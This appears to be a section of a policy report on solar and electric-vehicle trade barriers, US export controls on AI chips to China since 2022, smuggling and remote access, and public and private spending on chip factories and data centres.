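The United States imposed duties on Chinese solar cells in 2012. The European Union set duties and minimum prices in 2013 but let them expire in 2018. *The Power of Industrial Policy* (Gentile, Hémous and Marullaz, 2025) cites two studies of American solar tariffs, which found a modest rise in domestic production, a substantial fall in installations and losses for consumers. In the paper's own preliminary analysis of patents, Chinese competition reduced solar innovation elsewhere. Cheap panels therefore did some harm even to importing countries, but the tariffs were an expensive response.

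More recent trade barriers were much higher. The average tariff across the solar supply chain reached about 36% worldwide in 2024, nine times the previous year's level, according to the IEA's *The market value of key energy technologies reached record levels in 2025*. In the United States, domestic production of finished panels as a share of demand rose by 40 percentage points between 2023 and 2025. The IEA attributes much of the increase to tariffs, but new tax credits for manufacturers took effect in the same period.

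The United States chose to exclude Chinese electric cars almost entirely. Its tariff on Chinese battery-electric cars rose from 2.5% at the start of 2018 to 102.5% by the end of 2024. By then, less than 1% of its battery-electric car imports came from China. The European Union added duties of 7.8–35.5%, depending on the manufacturer, to its usual 10%. Chinese-made cars still accounted for almost 60% of its electric-car imports in 2025, but less than 20% of sales.

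American restrictions were less effective against Chinese batteries. The tariff rose from 3.4% to 28.4%, yet imports from China grew more than tenfold between 2018 and 2024 and reached 69% of American battery imports. Carmakers needed batteries and had too few suppliers outside China.

By 2026, some governments were looking for alternatives to high tariffs. Canada agreed to cut its 100% tariff on Chinese electric cars, initially for about 50,000 cars, in return for lower Chinese tariffs on farm products. The European Union allowed Chinese exporters to offer minimum prices in place of its extra duties. Volkswagen's joint venture in Anhui made the first such offer, which also included export quotas and investment in European production.

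### The Inflation Reduction Act and its cutbacks

In August 2022 the United States began to match China's support for manufacturing. The Inflation Reduction Act expanded tax credits for car buyers and gave firms a tax credit for each battery component they made in the country. Federal support for battery manufacturing rose from about $90 million in 2022 to $8.6 billion in 2024.

Private firms responded quickly, and investment in American battery factories more than tripled in 2023. In 2024, total American investment in electric-car and battery manufacturing exceeded China's for the first time, partly because Chinese investment fell sharply.

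*Industrial Policies for Multi-Stage Production* (Head, Mayer and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the law's local-production requirements quadruple the expansion of American battery-cell factories. But it also estimates that the requirements undo more than half of the increase in electric-car use that buyer subsidies would otherwise bring, because they raise car prices and make fewer cars eligible for the subsidies.

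In July 2025 Congress sharply reduced the incentives for electric cars, solar and wind power, although it kept tax credits for making batteries. The IEA now expects electric cars to make up just over 10% of new American car sales in 2030, whereas meeting the previous fuel-economy standard would have required more than 50%. The battery factories that firms have committed to build by 2030 could produce nearly twice what the country is expected to need in 2035. The United States is therefore still subsidizing battery factories, but its policy changes have eliminated many of the sales through which manufacturers would have gained experience.

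In March 2026 the European Commission proposed that some tax incentives and public purchases should favour cars assembled in the European Union with European parts and batteries. It also proposed conditions for large Chinese investments, such as forming joint ventures or licensing know-how, much as China once required of foreign carmakers. European battery makers may gain from protection because they have much to learn. But Chinese suppliers now have far more experience than Japanese and Korean firms had when China excluded them in 2016, so catching up will probably cost Europe more than it cost China.

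### Overcapacity and failed firms

Chinese governments supported so many producers that supply outgrew demand. In 2024 the world's factories could make more than twice as many solar panels and more than three times as many battery cells as buyers needed. China had received about 70% of world investment in clean-energy manufacturing since 2020. Panel prices fell by about 50% between 2023 and 2025, and battery pack prices fell by about 30%.

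Low prices helped buyers but hurt manufacturers. The ten largest solar manufacturers lost $4.5 billion in 2024. According to Yicai Global's *Chinese PV Firms Show Signs of Improvement*, large Chinese solar firms lost another 25 billion yuan ($3.7 billion) in the first three quarters of 2026, though their results improved in the third. Earlier slumps had already destroyed leading firms. Suntech, which grew with support from the city of Wuxi, was the world's largest panel maker before it defaulted on its bonds in 2013.

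The Chinese government is trying to limit the price war. Caixin Global's *China Moves to Rein In Solar Price War as Oversupply Batters Industry* (2026) reports new standards on energy use and cost accounting, which officials hope will discourage sales below cost and push weaker firms to merge or close. Demand may not do much to reduce the oversupply. TaiyangNews' *PV Market Faces Lower Demand And Persistent Overcapacity* reports that the research firm CRU expects world solar installations to fall by about 12% in 2026.

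Electric cars have a similar problem. China had about 200 manufacturers in 2024, very few of them profitable. Deese and colleagues count unusually low returns accepted by state shareholders as a subsidy, and this made up a quarter of China's support for cars and batteries. Much of this subsidy went to state-owned carmakers whose petrol cars were losing customers, so it kept weak firms in business without necessarily making China more competitive. Chinese firms are also exporting cars faster than they can sell them. By mid-2026, more than a million were waiting for buyers abroad, according to the IEA's *Quarterly sales of electric cars break records in several key markets*.

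Western firms failed too, with fewer successful competitors to take their place. Northvolt, a Swedish company meant to become Europe's own large battery maker, went bankrupt. So did several American and European makers of electric trucks, including Nikola, Proterra and Volta.

### Subsidies, competition or a lack of export controls

The evidence for subsidies is strongest where they helped Chinese firms produce more. City production subsidies led to more patents and larger firms, and the battery rule gave suppliers experience at the right time. Larger subsidies for buyers did not have the same effect everywhere. Britain's subsidy per electric car was roughly three times France's, but sales were similar and neither country came to dominate production.

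Rising demand for energy also contributed to the growth of China's solar industry. In the model by Banares-Sanchez and colleagues, China's solar revenue nearly quadruples without any city subsidies, mainly because of this demand. But national subsidies in China and Europe created some of that demand, so the result understates the role of governments as a whole.

Competition and product quality help explain which firms succeeded. CSIS credits recent progress in Chinese electric cars mainly to independent private companies such as BYD, Geely and XPeng, and finds that their cars now have better batteries, design and software. Mazzocco (2023) told a congressional commission that many established carmakers had dismissed electric cars until recently, giving Chinese firms a chance to overtake them. According to the IEA, firms that mainly make petrol and diesel cars still have about 98% of the market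 for those cars but only about 55% of electric-car sales.

Sales abroad also suggest the products are good value. Outside China, Europe and the United States, imports from China rose from about 10% of electric-car sales in 2021 to 55% in 2025. In Mexico, these imports helped bring the average price of a battery-electric car down to that of a conventional one. However, some of these low prices reflect subsidies and losses that would be hard to sustain.

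The effects of subsidies and competition are therefore hard to separate. Cities backed their own manufacturers, which created many competitors. The price war then forced those firms to improve or fail, much as Sullivan described. A government that subsidised a single national champion might spend less and get a weaker firm.

There is less support for the argument that the West lost because it did not impose export controls early enough. Foreign carmakers did transfer technology through the joint ventures that China required from the mid-1990s, and early Chinese solar firms bought production equipment from Europe and the United States. Controls on that equipment might have delayed them. But American controls on batteries would have done little unless Japan and South Korea had also imposed them, because Japanese and South Korean firms were then more efficient than China's. Controls also could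 not have stopped Chinese firms from learning through their own production, or made Western carmakers take electric cars seriously.

China now uses export controls to protect its position. It has restricted exports of graphite since 2023, and in 2025 it also restricted exports of technology for processing lithium and making some battery cathodes. Western countries can assemble many of their own panels and batteries, but they depend on China for earlier stages of production. South Korea, Indonesia and Japan are the main alternative sources of anode material, but together they cannot make enough to meet demand outside China.

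## US controls on AI chips for China since 2022

China depends on American designs, Taiwanese factories and Dutch machines for the most advanced AI chips. In October 2022 the United States introduced controls to exploit this dependence and slow China's progress in AI. It tightened the controls when Nvidia redesigned its chips to avoid them, but later let Nvidia sell some of the restricted chips in return for part of the proceeds. By December 2026 Congress was close to limiting the president's freedom to approve such sales.

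### Why AI developers need these chips

Developers train an AI model by adjusting billions of numbers, called parameters, until the model's answers improve. Most of the work is multiplying large tables of numbers, and few of the multiplications depend on each other. A graphics processing unit (GPU), a type of chip that Nvidia first sold for video games, does thousands of them at once, so it finishes far sooner than an ordinary processor. Training a large model takes thousands of GPUs working together, and the links between them have to be fast because each GPU sits idle while it waits for results from the others.

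Running a finished model (inference) depends more on memory. Suppose a model has 100 billion parameters of one byte each and uses all of them for every word it writes. A chip that reads 4,000 gigabytes a second from memory can read all the parameters 40 times a second, so it can write at most 40 words a second for one user, however fast it calculates. To read data faster, AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips placed beside the processor.

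### A limit that Nvidia could design around

American officials rate AI chips by total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length.

The bit length is how many binary digits each number takes up. A chip can usually do twice as many operations on numbers half as long, so multiplying by the bit length gives roughly the same score at either length. Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, does 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 312 × 16 = 4,992.

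The Commerce Department's export control bureau, BIS, set the first limits in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). A chip needed a licence for China if its total processing performance (TPP) was at least 4,800 and it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more, a limit described by the law firm Covington (2022). Nvidia's A100 met both conditions. Nvidia responded with the A800, which calculated just as fast but exchanged data at only 400 gigabytes a second. Nvidia similarly modified its newer H100 to make the H800.

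Chinese firms could buy Nvidia's H800 chip for nearly seven months, according to *The H20 Problem* by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. China's DeepSeek later trained its V3 and R1 models largely on Nvidia chips, including H800s. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* quotes Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, warning Nvidia that if it redesigned a chip to get around a limit, she would control it "the very next day".

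In October 2023 the department dropped the link-speed test because it believed the redesigned chips could train AI models nearly as well. It also wanted to stop Chinese firms from combining many weaker chips, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Simply lowering the TPP limit would also have affected gaming chips and outdated data-centre chips, so the department added performance density, which is TPP divided by the processor's area in square millimetres. Newer manufacturing methods fit more computing into each square millimetre, so density helps distinguish modern chips from old ones.

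Under the new rule, a data-centre chip needed a full licence if its TPP was at least 4,800, or if its TPP was at least 1,600 and its density at least 5.92. A weaker chip needed an expedited licence if its TPP was at least 2,400 and its density at least 1.6, or if its TPP was at least 1,600 and its density at least 3.2.

Nvidia then cut down the H100 to make the H20. The H20 does 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of 2,368, just under the 2,400 limit. It kept the H100's large processor, which measures about 814 square millimetres, so its density was only 2.9.

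| Nvidia chip | TPP | Licence for China, October 2022 rule | Licence for China, October 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 × 16 = 4,992 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 312 × 16 = 4,992 | No, because of slower links | Yes |
| H100 | 989.5 × 16 = 15,832 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | 989.5 × 16 = 15,832 | No, because of slower links | Yes |
| H20 | 148 × 16 = 2,368 | Not yet on sale | No |

The H100's total processing performance (TPP) is 6.7 times the H20's. But Tom's Hardware puts the H100's advantage in AI work at 3.3 to 6.69 times, depending on the task. The H20 had fast memory, which helps with inference, but neither TPP nor performance density measures memory speed.

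### Chipmaking machines and memory

Restricting finished chips would achieve little if China could make equally good chips itself, so the October 2022 rule also covered chipmaking equipment. The most important machines print circuits onto silicon with light. The finest circuits are easiest to print with extreme ultraviolet light, and only ASML makes machines that use it. The Dutch government has kept ASML from selling them to China. Chinese factories instead use older deep ultraviolet machines and print the finest patterns in several passes. Each extra pass takes time and can introduce faults, which reduce the share of usable chips.

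The United States needed allies to make these controls effective. In 2023 Japan began requiring licences for 23 types of technology, and the Netherlands did the same for ASML's more advanced deep ultraviolet machines, and later for servicing and spare parts. These allied controls share a weakness with CoCom's. Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2026) notes that both governments can still approve sales and that neither generally controls re-exports from other countries.

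In December 2024 the United States added high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to the controls. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls* explains that earlier rules had restricted AI processors but not the memory they need. The United States also claimed control over foreign chipmaking equipment that contained even one American chip, and it put 140 more Chinese and China-linked organisations on the Entity List.

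The strictest equipment rules applied to only 16 named organisations. CXMT, which leads China's effort to make high-bandwidth memory (HBM), isn't on the Entity List and can still buy American equipment. It raised a reported $8.6 billion on the Shanghai stock exchange in July 2026. The United States has therefore restricted China's memory imports while letting American firms help equip the company most likely to replace those imports.

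### Country tiers and their repeal

The first rule covered only China and Macau. In October 2023 the Commerce Department extended the chip controls to 43 more countries, mostly in the Middle East, Africa and Central Asia, and to subsidiaries of Chinese companies anywhere. CSET pointed out that Chinese firms could still rent the chips from cloud companies based elsewhere.

The Biden administration tried to close this gap in its last days with the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which divided countries into three tiers. The United States and 18 partners could buy chips without a licence. Most other countries faced limits on the total computing power each country and company could buy, although approved data centres could get a general authorisation. Officials would normally refuse licences for the last tier, which included China, Russia and North Korea. The rule also restricted exports of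 the parameters of the most advanced closed AI models but exempted open-weight models, which anyone can download.

Governments in the middle tier and some American companies objected. In May 2025, two days before firms had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would repeal the rule, but it didn't formally do so until November 2026. In the meantime, the department relied more on investigating suspicious sales than on requiring licences in advance. In February 2026 it reportedly circulated a draft rule that would have tied purchases of 200,000 chips or more to security guarantees or investment in American data centres, but it withdrew the draft in March.

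### Selling the H20 and H200

In April 2025 the department required a licence for the H20 and refused Nvidia's first application. In August it reversed its decision after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, reportedly negotiated with President Trump. Nvidia could sell the H20, and its competitor AMD could sell a similar chip, if each gave the government 15% of the proceeds.

That December, Trump announced that Nvidia could also sell the H200, with the US government taking 25% of the proceeds. The H200 has the same processor as the H100 but better memory. Its TPP is 15,832, more than that of any Chinese AI chip then available, according to a Bernstein Research report cited by the South China Morning Post. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* describes the H200 as having nine times more processing power than the controls allowed, apparently based on the 1,600 limit.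 The H200's TPP is only 3.3 times the higher limit of 4,800, but it was far above what Nvidia had previously been able to sell in China.

BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), issued in January, introduced case-by-case review of applications to export chips to China if the chip's TPP was below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth was below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's sales to China of a chip such as the H200 could not exceed half of its sales of that chip to American customers. The exporter also had to show that sales to China would not delay American orders, and the buyer had to keep unauthorised users off the chips.

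The payment raised a legal problem because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and another law stops the department from charging fees for export licences. The administration collected the money through an import tariff instead. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, but the January rule requires an American laboratory to test samples from each shipment before it goes to China, so the chips enter the United States first. There they face a 25% tariff unless they are for American use. The Congressional Research Service suggests Congress may still want to examine whether the government can legally receive this money.

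By May 2026 the department had reportedly approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. Documents that a House committee chairman later released showed approvals for companies that the US government had linked to the Chinese military.

### Chips for rent outside China

Chinese developers also rented chips they could not import. Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, released its Kimi 3 model in July 2026. Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, then accused the company of using Nvidia's GB300 servers in Thailand, probably to train its models. The GB300 belongs to Blackwell, the generation after the H200. Renting such chips abroad did not necessarily break American rules.

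The United States restricted this practice on November 19, 2026. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence if they know a data centre will give companies headquartered in China, or in certain other countries, access to chips with a combined TPP above 12 million. That limit allows 757 H200s, which have a TPP of 15,832 each. Linked data centres count as one, so a Chinese customer cannot avoid the limit by spreading its work among them. Data centres that already exceed the limit have until February 17, 2027, to get a licence.

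The rule also added licence requirements for AI chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, which officials considered likely routes to China. Companies with American headquarters or parents are exempt if the exporter reports the sales. Unusually, BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule.

Some companies cut back on Chinese customers at about the same time. Oracle reportedly cancelled a five-year agreement to provide Tencent data centres in Southeast Asia, after pressure from the administration. Nvidia reportedly told cloud companies to sell at least 51% of their services to non-Chinese customers in future contracts, which suggests some had depended mainly on Chinese customers.

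### Three bills before Congress

Congress has added three export control bills to its annual defence bill. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress more power over advanced chip exports. The Chip Security Act would require companies to track their chips to detect smuggling. The Match Act would press allies to restrict more sales of chipmaking equipment.

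Chris McGuire, who worked on the National Security Council under Biden, said lawmakers had softened the Match Act but that it would still stop suppliers from using American technology in several advanced tools they can now sell to China. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) also reports that the bill would require licences for remote use of AI chips. This would put a policy like the November rule into law, so a later administration could not simply repeal it.

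On December 8, 2026, a senior House Republican released the bill's text, which included all three measures. The next day, the Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reported that Congress was on track to pass them within days. The House had not yet voted on the text.

In 2025 Nvidia and the White House persuaded Congress to drop a similar measure, the Gain AI Act. Lawmakers became more willing to oppose Nvidia after learning of a relationship between Jensen Huang, its chief executive, and a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company that bought Nvidia's chips. American officials accuse the former executive of links to Chinese intelligence, which China denies. Huang denies sharing sensitive information.

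### What Huawei can make

Huawei's Ascend line is the best-known Chinese alternative to Nvidia's chips. DeepSeek's researchers rated the Ascend 910C at about 60% of the performance of Nvidia's H100. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* finds that the older 910B had a third of the H100's computing performance at a third of the price. A Chinese buyer could therefore get the same computing power from 910Bs for the same money, at least before counting electricity and slower data transfer. The smaller supply of Chinese chips was a larger problem.

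According to the Institute for Progress, Huawei used shell companies to obtain more than two million advanced processor dies, the pieces of silicon that hold a chip's circuits, from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. Each Ascend 910C chip uses two dies, so this was enough for about a million chips before losses in assembly. Production figures for Ascend chips therefore overstate what Chinese factories could make on their own.

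Memory became another limit. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi et al., 2025) calls high-bandwidth memory (HBM) the bottleneck in Huawei's production. China has reportedly asked the United States to relax its HBM controls. The request is good evidence that the shortage was real, because a government would be unlikely to use bargaining power on a part its own firms could easily make.

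Huawei can partly make up for weaker chips by using more of them. Its CloudMatrix system links 384 of its 910C chips. If DeepSeek's rating of the 910C applied to the whole system, it would match about 230 H100s, but it would still need scarce memory for all 384 chips. Combining weaker chips helps more when energy and space are the constraints than when memory is.

### Smuggling and alleged diversion

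Chinese firms have also obtained restricted Nvidia chips without a licence. In October 2026 the Israeli security company Lava reportedly found 32 Nvidia B300 chips, which exporters may not sell to China, in the networks of state-owned China Telecom. This proves little about the scale of smuggling, since 32 chips are a tiny fraction of what a large AI developer needs.

Megaspeed reportedly supplied $7.5 billion worth of Blackwell chips to data centres in Southeast Asia that Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent used. Much of this may have been lawful at the time because the chips stayed outside China. A federal indictment alleges that Megaspeed also helped divert AI technology into China, but the company denies wrongdoing. Nvidia says it stopped direct sales to Megaspeed in June 2025, although trade data reportedly show that Nvidia equipment reached companies linked to Megaspeed after that.

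Penalties for equipment and software suppliers provide firmer evidence of evasion. In February 2026 the American toolmaker Applied Materials agreed to pay a $252 million penalty for sending SMIC about $126 million of equipment through South Korea in 56 unlawful shipments. Cadence, an American maker of chip design software, pleaded guilty in 2025 to illegal sales to a Chinese military university between 2015 and 2021.

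These cases took years to come to light, and licensing is partly meant to prevent such delays. Former officials argue that the AI Diffusion Rule would have made the department examine Megaspeed's customers before the chips left. The tracking requirement in the Chip Security Act could help find chips that have moved to another country. It would be less useful against renting, because rented chips stay in the buyer's data centre.

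### Compute and better algorithms

Moonshot reportedly also had access to about 20,000 H200s through an agreement with Alibaba. By a rough calculation that assumes each chip achieves 40% of its maximum speed at 16-bit precision, 20,000 H200s could train a model that needs 10²⁶ operations in just under five months. The 757 H200s that a Chinese company can rent from a data centre without triggering the November rule would need more than ten years. The limit would therefore prevent a training run of that size, but a company with Moonshot's reported access to Alibaba's chips could still complete one.

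Besides training large models, researchers need chips to test ideas beforehand, and companies need many more to serve users. Suppose one country has ten times as much compute as its rival, and a better algorithm halves the compute needed to train a model. Once both use the algorithm, the first country still has ten times the capacity, but the rival can train a model of any given quality with half as many chips as before, so it can reach that quality sooner.

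This may help explain how Chinese developers stayed within months of the American leaders despite having fewer good chips. It also suggests that the controls limit how many experiments a Chinese company can run and how many users it can serve more than they limit its ability to train one strong model.

### China's retaliation and its limits on Nvidia

China has resisted the controls by restricting exports of materials whose supply it dominates, including the chipmaking metals gallium and germanium, and rare-earth magnets. In October 2025 it announced much broader licensing rules for rare earths, battery materials and related equipment, which would also have required foreign companies to disclose how they used these products. Shipments of some of the goods slowed sharply or stopped.

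The two governments then made a deal in which China suspended the new rules for a year, and the United States suspended a rule that would have extended Entity List restrictions to any company at least half-owned by listed organisations. The United States later extended its suspension to January 10, 2027. It also added no Chinese firms to the list from October 2025 until late November 2026, when it added seven organisations, including several tied to Megaspeed and Alibaba. China's control of rare earths therefore seems to have led to real US concessions on export controls.

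China has also limited what its companies buy from Nvidia. After the United States allowed sales of the H20, Chinese officials raised security concerns about it and effectively blacklisted another Nvidia chip designed for their market. They now decide which companies may import advanced chips and how many. An estimated 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong in November 2026, awaiting Chinese approval. By DeepSeek's rating, those chips have about as much computing power as a million Ascend 910Cs, the number Huawei could have made from its TSMC dies.

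Chinese leaders may be holding back the H200s to protect demand for Huawei's chips or to press for better ones. They have been more open to Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500, a workstation chip. Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent have reportedly ordered up to three million. Controls are lighter on workstation chips than on data-centre chips, so these orders could test the distinction officials drew between the two in 2023.

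China applies similar pressure to equipment makers. Companies that build or expand chip factories in China must buy at least half of their equipment from Chinese suppliers. In October 2026 the government restricted or banned exports of 23 AI technologies, including large models and some chip designs. China has condemned the three bills before Congress. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) quotes a Chinese embassy spokesperson as saying that damaging supply chains "serves no one's interest".

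### Denying China chips or selling to it

Supporters of the controls argue that China's AI developers lack good chips more than anything else. The Institute for Progress's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China* opposed H200 sales because they would give China better chips, and many more of them, than its own companies could make. It argued that the sales would also free Huawei, which was still short of memory, from having to supply every Chinese developer.

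Critics reply that withholding American chips from China creates customers for Huawei and SMIC. The studies of earlier controls on Chinese firms support this, since domestic suppliers gained business when American ones withdrew. But in 2014, well before these controls, China set a goal of leading the world in chipmaking, and its purchasing rules already favour domestic suppliers. Selling it chips would therefore reduce the pressure to develop substitutes but not remove it. The critics' argument is weaker against controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and chipmaking machines, because Chinese firms need both to make the substitutes.

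Nvidia argues that Chinese developers who use its chips will keep writing software for them, which would leave those developers dependent on an American company and give Huawei fewer users. The White House found this persuasive in 2025. According to TechRadar's *Is the US afraid of Huawei*, officials considered options from a full ban to flooding the market with American chips, and Huawei's CloudMatrix system influenced their decision to allow the H200. Sales also bring in money that Nvidia can spend on research. Bill Perry worried that refusing export licences would sacrifice this benefit.

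The H200s waiting in Hong Kong weaken the argument that selling chips to China makes it dependent on Nvidia. Nvidia can build dependence only if China lets its companies buy the chips, and Chinese officials can stop the purchases once domestic chips are good enough. Some experts also point out that the controls protect Nvidia from competition, since they keep Huawei from openly using TSMC's factories. Chip sales probably help Nvidia's near-term revenue more than they help long-term American influence over Chinese software.

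A compromise would combine a ban on the newest chips, limits on sales of older ones, and strict rules for memory and chipmaking equipment. The January 2026 rule did part of this by capping the H200's performance and tying its sales to American supply. Combining controls can preserve some revenue and limit the harm if one control fails, but it also requires officials to monitor many more sales. The Megaspeed case suggests the Commerce Department struggled to monitor sales even with fewer rules.

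The layers also shift as technology improves. The H200 was far too powerful to export under the 2023 limits, yet officials approved it once Nvidia had a better generation to sell at home. When Nvidia's next generation, Rubin, arrives, the company may argue that Blackwell is old enough to sell to China. Accepting that argument would bring back the sliding scale that Sullivan rejected in 2022, and the US would aim to stay one generation ahead instead of as far ahead as possible. The 18-month ban in the AI Overwatch Act would postpone that decision, but Congress would face it again in 2028.

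## Public and private money for chips and data centres

The United States restricts China's access to AI chips and also pays companies to build chip factories at home. China invests in its own chipmakers, and the European Union plans to support large AI data centres. These programmes cost billions of dollars a year, but a few American companies together spend far more, mostly on data centres.

### The main programmes in dollars a year

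| | Total | Period | Average a year | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHIPS Act support for factories | $39 billion | 2022–2026 | $8 billion | US government |
| China's three national chip funds | $101 billion | 2014–2026 | At most $8 billion | Finance ministry, state banks and other mainly state-owned investors |
| European AI gigafactories (planned) | $34 billion | 2027–2035 | $4 billion | One-third governments, two-thirds private investors |
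| Alibaba's cloud and AI plan of February 2025 | $56 billion | Three years | $19 billion | Alibaba |
| Capital spending of five American companies | Up to $828 billion | 2026 | Up to $828 billion | The companies |

The table converts Chinese figures at 6.8 yuan to the dollar. The average for the chip funds assumes that they have already invested all their capital, so the true figure is lower. The European period is an assumption based on when the money should become available.

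Among American companies, Amazon plans to spend $220 billion in 2026, Google's parent Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion, Meta up to $145 billion and SpaceX up to $88 billion (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*). The first four spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier (Fitzgerald, 2026, *Follow the CAPEX*). At that rate, they spend as much as the whole CHIPS Act factory programme every 17 days.

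The rows are not strictly comparable. The American government also gives chipmakers a tax credit with no fixed limit, and Chinese local governments provide money and cheap land that the national funds' figures leave out. Grants are not repaid, whereas China's funds buy shares that they may later sell at a profit. The American companies build in many countries, and about a third of Amazon's third-quarter spending went to things other than its cloud business. No plausible correction for these differences would make the public programmes as large as the private spending.

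### Grants, a tax credit and a stake in Intel

The American share of world chipmaking capacity fell from about 37% in 1990 to 10% in 2022, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act* (2026). By January 2025 the Commerce Department had promised 19 companies $30.7 billion in awards and $5.5 billion in loans for 40 projects. About 59% of the award money was for the most advanced processors and 20% for advanced memory. The department pays companies as they reach agreed milestones, the last of which is due in 2033, so it may not pay out much of the money for years.

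For many companies, the tax credit is probably worth more than the awards. It originally covered 25% of the cost of chip factories and equipment, and Congress raised it to 35% in 2025. Samsung, for example, planned to spend $37 billion in Texas and won an award of about $4.7 billion, or 13% of that. If all that spending qualified for the higher rate, the credit would be worth another $13 billion. Companies must start construction before the end of 2026 to claim it.

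In August 2025 the Trump administration turned Intel's award into a 9.9% stake in the company. The government agreed to pay Intel $8.9 billion, including $3.2 billion for a secure supply of military chips, and released the company from the milestones for its commercial factories. Taxpayers may share in Intel's profits, but the government gave up its most direct way of making the company build. The government can buy another 5% at $20 a share if Intel gives up majority ownership of its manufacturing business, which is meant to discourage Intel from selling that business.

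### Factories that opened late

| Factory | First planned opening | Later plan | Reasons given |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC, Arizona, first factory | 2024 | 2025 | Too few workers able to install the equipment |
| TSMC, Arizona, second factory | 2026 | 2028, then 2027 | Uncertain federal funding; AI demand then brought the date forward |
| Intel, Ohio | 2026 | 2030 | Business needs and market demand |
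| Micron, New York | 2028 | 2030 | Shortages of labour and supplies; environmental review |

The programme itself caused some delay. The department announced its first final award in September 2024, more than two years after the law passed, and 12 more companies with preliminary agreements were still waiting in June 2026. Samsung postponed full production in Texas by at least a year while it reportedly pressed officials for its money.

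TSMC's first Arizona factory is the clearest success so far. In October 2025 Nvidia announced that the factory had produced its first wafer of Blackwell chips. A subsidy can pay for a factory without ensuring that other companies will buy its chips. Intel was still building in Ohio in 2026, although it had warned that it might cancel the project if it could not find more customers.

### How much investment the subsidies caused

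Suppose a government gives companies $10 billion and they then invest $100 billion. If they had already planned to invest $80 billion, the subsidy caused only $20 billion of the investment, or two dollars for each public dollar rather than ten.

The best evidence on the CHIPS Act concerns jobs. NBER's *Job Growth in Counties Targeted by the CHIPS and Science Act* summarises a study by Bilge Erten, Joseph Stiglitz and Eric Verhoogen, who compared employment across counties using difference-in-differences. They estimate that the law created about 15,000 semiconductor jobs and up to twice as many in construction and among suppliers.

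The Brookings Institution reports that employment and wages began to rise a year before the law was signed, after the Senate passed an earlier version in June 2021. The researchers think companies hired because they expected the money. If so, a study using data only from August 2022 onwards would miss part of the law's effect. But chips were also in short supply worldwide in 2021, and some of these companies might have expanded without any subsidy. Job numbers are also a poor guide to investment, because chip factories are expensive and employ relatively few people.

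Evidence from individual factories is mixed on whether the subsidies changed companies' plans. GlobalFoundries reportedly waited for the law to pass before submitting construction plans for a second factory in New York, which suggests that the subsidy mattered. TSMC, however, brought its second Arizona factory forward because AI companies wanted more chips. TSMC and Micron also raised their planned investment so much that their awards fell below 4% of the total, and only Micron received more money, $275 million. President Trump considers tariffs a better incentive than grants, and the threat of them may have contributed to these increases. The awards probably affected when and where some companies built, but much of the later investment is hard to attribute to them.

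### China's chip funds

China set up its first national chip fund in 2014 with 138.7 billion yuan, followed by a second of about 204 billion yuan in 2019 and a third of 344 billion yuan in 2024. The funds buy stakes in chipmakers and their suppliers, which can keep a company investing during a slump, as bank support did for Japanese memory makers. Fund managers also have great power over who gets the money, and in 2022 the authorities opened corruption investigations into several of them.

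China's third chip fund is slightly larger than the first two combined. China created it less than two years after the CHIPS Act and the October 2022 chip controls, so it may have been a response to either or both. The US increased its chip tax credit in 2025, which suggests a subsidy race in which neither side gains much by matching the other.

China's gains are clearest in older types of chip, which go into cars, appliances and many weapons. It had about a third of world capacity for these chips in 2024, according to industry estimates. Its share may grow because TSMC and other large manufacturers are reportedly cutting back on older chips to make advanced ones. Chinese toolmakers have also won more business, especially in etching and cleaning equipment, but they cannot yet make substitutes for ASML's best machines. Subsidies contributed to these gains, but American controls and China's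 own purchasing rules also pushed its factories towards domestic tools.

Progress in AI chips is slower. The Chinese business newsletter 赛格大道 (2026) estimates in *全国500座智算中心* ("The country's 500 AI computing centres") that SMIC's 7-nanometre lines can produce about 2.6 million AI chips a year, while demand for domestic AI chips exceeds 4.2 million. More money will not close that gap quickly while SMIC lacks the best equipment.

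### Computing centres without customers

By June 2026 China had more than 500 AI computing centres in use and nearly 400 planned or under construction. The central government had encouraged cities to build somewhat ahead of demand, according to Sinolytics' *China's AI compute centers*. The government also wanted to move computing work that could tolerate delays to the west of the country, where the climate is cool and electricity is cheap. Xinhua's *China leverages green power to fuel computing boom* (2026) describes a solar farm in the western region of Ningxia that supplies data centres directly, and a 1.5-gigawatt wind farm under construction nearby that will provide power at night.

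Many centres have too few customers. A research institute owned by Inspur, a Chinese server maker, puts average use at about 30%. A government institute found that users took up 1.4 billion of the 3.8 billion chip-hours available in 2025, or 37%. The often-repeated claim that 80% of capacity is idle is less reliable. TechRadar traces it to Chinese press reports from early in the boom, and Huxiu's *中国算力过剩是个伪命题* (2026) ("China's computing surplus is a false problem") objects that a later version of the claim mixed AI centres with ordinary data centres.

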